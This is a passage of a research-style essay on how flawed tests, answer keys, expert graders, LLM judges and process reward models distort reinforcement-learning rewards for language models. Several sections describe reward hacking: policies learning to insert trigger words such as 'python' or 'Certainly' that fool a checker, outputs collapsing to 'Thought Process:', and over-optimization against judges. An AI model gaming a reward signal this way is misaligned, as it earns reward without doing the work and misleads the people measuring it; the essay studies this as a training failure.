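Automatic checks also reject good work. Among the 27 issues covered by the 31 failing patches, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined from the same benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team re-verified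 the flaws they flagged.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that require a detail missing from the description. In one problem from the project pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails as soon as the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests check behavior beyond what is described. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a fix that dealt with three.

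Much of the disagreement comes from how the two organizations chose their samples. OpenAI audited only problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. Even a strong model keeps failing problems whose tests reject correct patches, so this sample was bound to contain many bad tests. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and any flaws in the unaudited problems would add to that. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random draw. Even if the sample had been random, one case in 27 issues would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

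OpenAI also counted problems whose tests would reject some correct patches, while METR counted issues where the tests had rejected a correct patch. An unfair test doesn't change the result when the patch is wrong anyway, as was often the case for the weaker models in METR's study. As models improve, they write fewer wrong patches, so unfair tests cause a larger share of their failures.

Unfair tests can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the finished software's release notes. Training on such a test would reinforce recall of the original fix.

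OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. Some of its tests err in the other direction by letting incomplete fixes pass. The engineers who reviewed the tasks picked these low-coverage tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

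Answer keys have the same weakness. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists reviewed 56 of the 70 challenges in the CritPt benchmark, corrected reference solutions and added assumptions needed for a unique answer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 87% on the challenges they kept, compared with a reported 32% on the full set. The two sets differ, so bad grading doesn't explain the whole gap, but a model trained on the original key would have lost reward for many correct answers.

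### Right answers with wrong proofs

The equivalent test in mathematics is to keep the solutions with a correct final answer and have people grade the reasoning that leads to it. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Open Proof Corpus*, as part of a larger project in which 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs by six models. All the judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. For 112 problems from contests that grade only the answer, the team kept only solutions with a correct answer, all of which would have received full reward under RLVR.

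Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores when only their final answers were checked. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%.

The judges also made mistakes. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, so Dekoninck and colleagues infer that each judge errs on about 5% of proofs. Judges would therefore mark about 5% of a model's proofs wrong even if all of them were flawless. If judges err equally often on good and bad proofs, about 3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right answers and 28% of o3's actually have bad proofs. Even a perfect judge could then add at most about 0.2 bits of information per passing solution for Gemini and 0.85 bits for o3. The same expert, grading solutions to the same problems, would be far more useful for training o3 than for training Gemini.

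Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems and on geometry. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an earlier study by Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) of solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the IMO. When o1 reached the right answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for DeepSeek-R1. Both the models and the problems differ from those in the Open Proof Corpus, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models.

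Newer models solve nearly every problem in math contests that grade only the final answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, and concludes that such contests no longer separate the best models. Proofs still show differences between them. In the same paper, people grading solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models, a quality separate from correctness.

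Research-level proofs leave more room for errors that a final-answer check misses. In *IMProofBench* (2025), whose later results include 2026 models, GPT-5.4 gave a complete solution to 49% of the questions and scored 75% on the part graded by final answer. The difference between these figures is not the share of right answers with bad proofs, because only 45 questions have both kinds of grade. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university mathematics, reports that graders find many proofs with a sound structure and a few subtle but fatal gaps, which can be found only by following the argument.

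### Error rates and the factor J

Gupta and Joshi put errors like these into a common form. The false positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of bad outputs that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of good outputs that it rejects. They combine into

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A good output earns an average reward of $1 - \rho^-$ and a bad one earns $\rho^+$, so $J$ is the average difference in reward between good and bad outputs. GRPO uses only differences in reward, so a checker with $J = 0.5$ gives half the signal of a perfect one, although dividing by the standard deviation complicates this a little. At $J = 0$ the reward is unrelated to quality, and below 0 training favors bad outputs.

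In the worked example with 100 outputs, 30 of the 70 bad ones passed and no good one failed, so $\rho^+ = 0.43$, $\rho^- = 0$ and $J = 0.57$. The tests in METR's 2026 study gave similar values. Per 100 attempts, 56 patches passed, of which about 24 were bad after the adjustment for strict reviewers. If 4% of the 44 failures were good, then $\rho^+$ is about 0.36, $\rho^-$ about 0.05 and $J$ about 0.6. This rough estimate suggests that the tests passed good patches more often than bad ones, but still passed many bad ones.

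Different checkers make different kinds of errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a $J$ of 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving a $J$ of 0.50. These rates count an output as good if its final answer is right. If the reasoning must also be sound, rollout C, whose two errors cancel, is a false positive, and the rule-based checker's false positive rate would probably be above zero.

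Many wrong rejections result from differences in notation, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) measures these errors without human graders. It rewrites a reference answer in a form that is certain to be equivalent, so any rejection is a proven false negative. It also changes the answer's meaning, so any acceptance is a false positive. According to Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, so it would have accepted 9,999 instead of 10,000 as the sum of the first 100 odd numbers.

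### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Two checkers with the same $J$ can have very different effects on training. If errors are random, undeserved rewards go to different kinds of output each time, and their effects largely cancel over many groups. Lv and colleagues, one of the teams in Gupta and Joshi's survey, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers $J$ to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when trained with correct rewards.

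That result probably overstates how much reward noise a policy can tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the team reversed 30% of the rewards. Another team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is closely related to the Qwen model, with purely random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21 points. One explanation is that many of the problems were already in the model's training data, so almost any further training could make it produce the answers.

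Systematic errors are different because a property of the output triggers them. Suppose a checker accepts any output that contains the word "python". At first, only a few rollouts contain it. In a group where most rollouts fail, those few get a large positive advantage, so the word becomes more common in the next batch. Eventually every rollout contains the word and gets a reward of 1, which leaves no gradient to make the model stop using it.

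Egashira and colleagues built a checker with this flaw for arithmetic tasks. The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the policy gained too little from using it. In their experiments, the loss in accuracy grew with how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the policy produced it before training.

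An audit before training can miss this kind of error. If 1% of bad outputs contain the trigger, $J$ starts at 0.99. If the policy then learns during training to use the trigger every time, $\rho^+$ rises to 1 and $J$ falls to 0.

Models don't always learn to exploit naturally occurring flaws in a checker. Zhang trained on programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. The measured training reward was about 8 points too high, but accuracy on held-out problems barely changed, and the share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps. LLM judges seem riskier. In one run, where the judge gave too much credit for the opening words of an argument, 94% of the policy's outputs came to consist only of "Thought Process:".

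This suggests that the faults the maintainers and proof judges found matter to different degrees in training. Leaving out documentation doesn't help a patch pass hidden tests, so training on tests alone neither corrects nor encourages that fault. Guessing a formula from the first few cases, as rollout B did, helps whenever the policy can't derive the answer, so training on an answer key makes guessing more common, and an expert who marks down the guess counteracts that effect. None of the experiments above directly tests whether the faults differ in this way.

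### Could better checks close the gap?

One objection is that the checks were poor, and that money for experts would be better spent improving them. METR's 2025 study recorded every kind of fault in each patch, so we can examine how many of them a program could have caught. The counts below cover the four patches that passed the human-written tests.

| Fault | Patches with it | What a program can test | What it can't |
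|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, style rules, types | 3 | Nearly everything | Very little |
| Core functionality | 1 | Any behavior that someone has specified | Which behavior is right when the issue doesn't specify it |
| Too few tests | 4 | How much of the code the tests run | Whether they check the behavior that matters |
| Documentation | 3 | Whether it exists and has the required parts | Whether it is accurate and helpful |
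| Other code quality | 2 | Length, duplicated code | Whether the next developer can understand and change it |

Each patch had at least three of the five kinds of fault, so perfect automatic checks for any two kinds would still have left every patch with a fault. Even if programs could catch every problem with formatting, functionality and missing tests, at least three of the four patches would still have poor documentation or poor code. Four patches are far too few to give a reliable proportion, but they show that formatting was not the main obstacle. Of the reasons in METR's 2026 study, "breaks other code" is the easiest to check automatically, because a project can run more of its existing tests.

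Even for functionality, writing another test isn't always enough. One of the 2025 tasks asked for a function that applies an operation to every element of an array. The model's version returned the array afterwards, while the human version returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify either, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure which was right. A program could easily check this, but only after someone who knew the library decided what the function should return.

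Writing tests for code quality also risks new false negatives. In another task, the model wrote a function for slicing text that contains emoji. The function passed all 26 tests, but the code was wordy and didn't use `numGraphemeClusters`, a helper function the project already had. A test that required the helper would reject any good patch that solved the problem another way, which is the same flaw OpenAI found with `get_annotation`. Having a language model write the tests is risky too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak checkers were defective and rejected the reference solution.

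Better checks work well against some errors. In Zhang's experiment, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrong acceptances. In another project, an automated procedure that tested each repair fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60, less than any expert would charge to read rollouts. A repaired check also protects every later rollout, and any cost comparison should include that saving.

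Mathematics already has the stricter check, because a formal proof in Lean can't contain a logical gap. In 2025, though, it was hard to get models to write one. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% in ordinary prose, while the best openly available formal prover solved less than 19%. Formal proof also moves part of the expert's work earlier. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone who understands the original problem still has to confirm that the statement matches it.

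## How reliable expert judgement is, and how much of it a model can supply

The worked example with 100 outputs assumed an expert who is right 85% of the time. Researchers can rarely measure that figure directly, because they would need to know the true quality of every output. They can measure how often experts disagree, which puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. If every output is either good or bad, one of the two experts must be wrong whenever they disagree, so a pair that disagrees on 20% of outputs has an average error rate of at least 10%.

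Two experts' average error rate is higher than half their disagreement rate if both are sometimes wrong about the same output. If each is right with probability $a$ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Two experts who are each right 85% of the time therefore agree on 74.5% of outputs. If they agree on only 60%, each is right about 72% of the time. In the worked example, this reduces the information that one expert adds about a passing output from 0.39 bits to 0.15.

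### Agreement, reliability and averaging

Some agreement is luck. According to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, the physicians who graded answers for HealthBench decided that an answer met a criterion 77% of the time. Two people who ticked boxes at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time ($0.77^2 + 0.23^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

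$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two experts who are each 85% accurate would have a kappa of 0.49 when grading the passing outputs, half of which are good.

For numerical scores, researchers more often report reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between outputs rather than from error. They usually estimate it with an intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the variation between outputs with the variation between raters of the same output. If one rater has reliability $r$ and the raters' errors are independent, the mean of $k$ raters has reliability

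$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Suppose a single rater's reliability is $r = 0.5$, with quality and error each contributing a variance of 1. Averaging three raters' scores leaves the quality variance at 1 and cuts the error variance to 1/3, so reliability rises to $1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75$. With nine raters, it would reach 0.90.

Yes-or-no grades improve in a similar way. In the worked example, one expert who is 85% accurate would add 0.23 bits per output. Three such experts, judging independently, would add 0.44 bits, which is less than twice as much information, at three times the price.

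### Error, shared bias and different standards

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from rater to rater. Suppose half of each rater's error variance comes from a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for longer answers. This shared bias raises the correlation between two raters' scores from 0.5 to 0.75, but quality still accounts for only half the variance in one rater's scores. Averaging three raters raises that share to 0.60, compared with 0.75 if they had no shared bias, and even an unlimited number of raters would raise it only to 0.67. High agreement can therefore reflect shared bias as well as accuracy.

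Experts may also disagree because they want different things. Rollout B found the sum of the odd numbers by noticing a pattern and guessing. One teacher might give it 8 out of 10 for a good conjecture, and another might give it 3 because it proves nothing. Neither teacher has made a mistake, and the average of 5.5 matches neither standard. The teachers disagree about what $Q$ is, so the trainer has to choose a standard before asking how accurate either teacher is. Different standards may also explain why METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

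In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 language model answers on eight factors. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures agreement between raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30. If the disagreement had been random, averaging the three ratings would have raised reliability to between 0.23 and 0.56. But the study found that the disagreement was systematic, with each psychiatrist following a coherent clinical philosophy. A reward model trained on the average ratings would therefore learn a compromise that none of the three had recommended.

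### Measured agreement in medicine and other occupations

HealthBench is the largest of these sources on expert agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a given criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was a kappa of a little under 0.4.

Very little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Those differences accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and GRPO would remove much of their effect if one physician graded all the rollouts for a prompt. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as noise specific to each case, but their statistical model has no term for how good each answer was, so the remainder must include differences in quality that the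 physicians agreed on. A disagreement rate of 22% implies that disagreement makes up about 60% of the total variance.

Some of the disagreement between physicians looks avoidable. They split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Writing clearer prompts may be cheaper than hiring more graders, although these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate random error from stable differences of opinion. Random error can be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

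*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement between experts across 44 occupations. This OpenAI benchmark consists of tasks from professionals' actual work, which take an expert seven hours on average. Experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by a human professional and a model. A verdict for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a verdict for the human as 0, and the agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their verdicts. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. Two graders who chose verdicts at random with the same probabilities would average at least 50%, so the equivalent of kappa is at most about 0.42. Experts therefore did not reach high agreement, even though each comparison took them over an hour.

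Experts agree more when they answer narrower questions. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three experts checked financial reports against individual criteria and agreed 81.1% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.62. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how far emotional-support messages soothed, reframed or endorsed what a person had written. Their kappa ranged from 0.80 for soothing to 0.40 for endorsing.

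All four studies also compared a model with the experts. The HealthBench figures below come from *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which studied Google's AI Overviews and repeated the original comparison on 3,000 examples. They use macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight however common each is.

| Study | Graders | Expert–expert agreement | Model–expert agreement |
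|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, in *Does the Citation Matter?* | Physicians, usually two per case | 0.681 (macro-F1) | 0.707 (GPT-4.1) |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Three professionals per piece of work | 70.8% | 65.7% (grader based on GPT-5) |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Three finance experts | 81.1%, κ = 0.62 | 84.8%, κ = 0.69 (panel of three models) |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Two experts | κ = 0.40 to 0.80 | κ = 0.63 to 0.72, against the experts' mean |

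The same pattern appears in law. In *LexRubric* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model agreed with three legal experts on 79.4% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59.

### How to read a judge that agrees as well as an expert

These results are the strongest argument for replacing experts with an LLM judge. If the trainer already has a judge, the expert has to add information beyond both the checker's verdict and the judge's. The relevant quantity is then $I(Q;E \mid V,M)$, where $M$ is the judge's verdict. Suppose that, in the worked example, the judge is right on 92% of passing outputs and the expert on 85%, with independent errors. The expert would then add only 0.12 bits per passing output, compared with 0.39 without the judge. If the judge were right on only 70%, the expert would still add 0.33 bits.

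A judge that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other isn't always more accurate than they are. *What Users Cannot See* warns that averaging experts' ratings removes some of their individual error, which makes the average easier to match than a single expert. For example, if two experts each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.71 with true quality. A judge whose scores correlate with quality at only 0.65 is worse than either expert, but would correlate with their average at 0.53. Higher agreement does imply a better judge if the comparison is with individual experts and all errors are independent, but shared bias would invalidate that inference.

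The choice of expert reference can affect measured agreement even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts at rates from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. One of those judges agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in 51%.

Averages also hide differences between criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A judge that is good at spotting missing facts may be poor at judging whether a treatment suits the patient. Judges can also disagree with each other when they apply the same rubric. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used three strong models from different companies to compare pairs of answers under HealthBench's rubrics, and all three gave the same result for only 37.7% of pairs. Many of the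 results were ties, which a change in one criterion can break, so the low agreement overstates how differently the models assessed the answers.

When experts hold different standards, an LLM judge tends to apply only one of them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The examiners and models agreed where the regulations prescribed how to grade. On points the regulations didn't cover, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and nearly all the models followed the majority. Choosing the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts would therefore favour the majority's reading, even if the trainer wants the other one.

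### Can a model write the criteria?

Most of the evidence so far concerns model judges that had help from experts. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and GPT-4.1 only had to decide whether an answer met them. OpenAI trained the GDPval grader to compare work the way professionals do. These experiments show that models can apply experts' standards fairly consistently, but not that models could have come up with the standards.

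*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested how closely a model's rubrics match those written by physicians. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations that already had physician-written ones. Another model rated how similar in meaning each criterion was to its closest counterpart in the other rubric. The combined score was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose to 0.57 when Qwen was first given the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations. This improvement still comes from expert input, because it reuses rubrics that physicians wrote for other conversations.

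One conversation comes from a woman in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit. Both rubrics give points for advising her to arrange urgent transfer. The physicians' rubric also gives points for explaining what to do about heavy bleeding after the birth, and deducts 10 points for recommending maneuvers that a woman in labor can't perform on herself. Qwen's rubric, written without examples, includes neither.

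To find out whether the differences matter, Dhole and Agichtein used both sets of rubrics to score the same human-written answers. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.43 without examples and 0.55 with similar ones. That is low for a reward, but a simple mistake probably explains part of the disagreement. Half the criteria in Qwen's rubric for the labor conversation have the wrong sign. For example, an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications" loses five points. An answer that met all ten criteria would score zero, because it would gain 17 points and lose 17. Across all 300 conversations, Qwen's rubrics gave an average score of −0.035, compared with 0.366 for the physicians' rubrics, so the mistake was probably common. A program or a better prompt could correct the signs without any medical knowledge.

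The correlation also compares answers to different prompts, whereas GRPO needs a rubric that ranks several answers to the same prompt. Two rubrics could disagree about which prompts got good answers and still rank the answers to each prompt the same way, or the reverse. *RubricRAG* shows that a small model's criteria were more generic than physicians', but it doesn't measure how much worse they would be as a reward. Larger models may also write better rubrics.

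*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with people. Involving experts can produce better results. *RubricsTree* (2026), an evaluation system for health assistants, replaced overall scores with yes-or-no criteria. One panel of experts curated the system, and another panel of six tested it. The intraclass correlation between the automated scores and the second panel's rose from 0.29 to 0.88.

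### Why more judges add little

A trainer who distrusts a single judge might take a vote among several. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 human annotators.

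For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.391. The number of independent votes that would give an equally precise average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. Nine judges therefore amount to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to only 2.6.

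The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had kept the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, the panel had 1.99 effective votes.

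Some of these errors may reflect different standards, because the reference was the annotators' majority label on sentences that people often read differently. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes.

Newer models are more accurate, but more of their errors overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Adding other frontier models and five small open models raised that number to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right less often (91.5%, compared with 93.3% for the three alone) because the small models were much less accurate.

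The best addition to a panel is therefore an accurate rater whose mistakes differ from those of the other raters. An expert could be that rater, but neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues measured how much models' errors overlap with professionals' errors. That overlap largely determines how much an expert adds to a good judge. For example, if a confident tone misleads both the expert and the judge, the 0.12 bits calculated above would be too high.

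### From a fixed set of outputs to training

All of these studies test judges on existing outputs. A policy in training produces new ones, and its updates make highly rewarded outputs more common. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 95% of a test set, and half the disagreements are answers that it overrates. If those answers share a feature that the policy can reproduce, they can grow from 2.5% of outputs to most of them. The 95% figure wouldn't reveal this, because it was measured on the mix of answers from before training. Over-optimization, in which the reward rises but quality doesn't, can begin this way.

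A consistent judge may be easier to exploit than a group of inconsistent experts, because exploiting the same weakness earns a reward every time, whereas a phrase that impresses one expert may annoy the next. A bias that all the experts share would be just as easy to exploit, though. Some biases are harmless. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that LLM judges gave systematically higher ratings than people did, but GRPO would cancel that effect if the judges raised the ratings of all rollouts for a prompt by the same amount.

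*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items, but all the answers came from one model, and the paper doesn't claim that the result holds for other models' outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement can vary with the model being judged. Their GPT-5-based grader matched experts less well on work by capable OpenAI models, and they link this to evidence that models favor their own answers. A policy from the same family as its judge would benefit from this bias from the start of training.

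Gupta and Joshi report a larger drop in another setting, where a model that verified answers without a reference rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones. They compared different generators and didn't train any. In a training run on medical rubrics with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%.

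The same run with a strong judge showed no such trend, so a good enough judge may avoid it. Accuracy on a fixed set only roughly predicts which judges are good enough. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse than it was before training, and judges with at least 92% improved it. But in other studies, a much more accurate answer checker improved training by only 0.8 points, and a judge with a checklist trained better policies than reward models that scored higher on RewardBench.

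Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. For open-ended work, that means asking experts to grade a sample of those outputs without seeing the judge's scores. A trainer who uses a judge for every reward would still need some expert judgement to check that the judge remained accurate.

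## Marking the steps of an argument

An answer key covers only the last line of a solution, so rollout C, whose two errors cancel, gets the same reward as a sound derivation. One remedy is to have a person grade the earlier lines. Researchers call this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which grades only the result. Since nobody can read millions of rollouts, developers train a process reward model (PRM) to predict the marks a person would give.

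### From marks to a reward

Annotators don't usually have to mark every line. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake is a step that says something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. All steps before it count as correct, and it and all later steps count as incorrect.

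In one of their examples, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The rule applies to the model's solution as follows.

| Step | Answer key | Annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 outings × 2 masks = 6 masks a day | – | Correct |
| "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 masks | – | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | Match, reward 1 | Incorrect, because it follows a mistake |

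Suppose GRPO compares this rollout with three others that reach 12 by sound steps. Under the answer key, all four get a reward of 1, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If the reward is instead the annotator's verdict on the whole solution, each sound rollout gets an advantage of +0.58 and this one gets −1.73.

Whether that penalty is useful depends on the target quality $Q$. The arithmetic is correct, and the fault is a garbled phrase. The phrase would confuse a pupil, but it wouldn't matter to someone who only needs the number of masks.

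To train a PRM, developers usually treat marking as classification, according to *FreePRM* (2025). A language model reads the solution up to the end of a step and predicts the mark, and training raises the probability that it assigns to the annotator's actual mark. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then multiply the results to get one score for the whole solution:

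$$r(x, y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the PRM's probability that step $t$ is correct. If the PRM gave the three steps above 0.97, 0.10 and 0.60, the solution would score 0.06, while a three-step solution with 0.97 at every step would score 0.91.

A developer can use these scores to pick the best of many finished solutions or to choose each step as the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the product can serve as the reward for the whole rollout. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that gives each step its own reward. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end after it.

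If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its position gives $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information, while a pass-or-fail verdict gives at most 1 bit. When the final answer is wrong, the information about the mistake's position doesn't count toward $I(Q;E \mid V)$, but it helps determine what the policy should change.

### Word problems and two kinds of error

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. To qualify as annotators, recruits had to mark at least three of four test solutions correctly, and only 21 of 91 candidates qualified. After the team removed unreliable data, the training set had 1,560 marked solutions to 530 problems.

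The team measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. Annotators judged reasoning error on 200 problems per model.

The comparison also included an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns to predict whether a solution's final answer matches the answer key. For reinforcement learning, the team sampled 96 candidates at a time, kept the good ones and trained the policy to imitate them. The ORM ranked whole solutions, and the PRM ranked candidates for each next step. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

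| What trained the policy | What chose the solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer key | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
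| Human-written solutions, then PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained with an answer key gave nearly as many right answers as models trained on human-written solutions, but they reached those answers through bad reasoning far more often. Uesato and colleagues conclude that keeping reasoning errors low requires process-based feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

However, the step marks contributed little to the drop in reasoning error, most of which came with the human-written solutions and the ORM. Replacing the ORM with the PRM, with all else unchanged, lowered reasoning error from 4.4% to 3.5% when the reward model was used only to choose among solutions, and raised it from 3.4% to 3.8% when the reward model was also used to train the policy. Neither change is larger than the noise. The 3.8% is an average over two annotators, and it would be 0.5% if both had to find a mistake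 for an error to count and 7.1% if one were enough.

That range reflects a difficulty with marking steps. On the training data, where most solutions had wrong answers, annotators agreed 92% of the time on the first wrong step. On solutions with right answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance (kappa was 0.34). Errors that leave the answer correct are harder to spot than those that make it wrong, which are usually obvious. These annotators were therefore least reliable on solutions that matched the answer key, the only ones where their marks could add information about quality.

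The ORM's success is odd, since its labels came from the answer key alone. Its step-by-step predictions agreed with the annotators' marks 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM learned to recognize correct steps because doing so is easier than working out the final answer. Its standard for a correct step presumably came from the pretrained model. The researchers warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. By contrast, a manipulative step could well help an assistant get a high rating from users.

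The experiment was also a weak test of step marks. The ORM learned from 96 automatically labeled solutions per problem, while the PRM started from the ORM's weights and was trained further on only the 1,560 marked solutions.

### Choosing among solutions to harder problems

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used much more data and harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The annotators were data labelers who had to agree with the researchers' own marks on at least 75% of 30 test questions, so they were trained annotators more than experts. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and in the main phase they stopped at the first bad step. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

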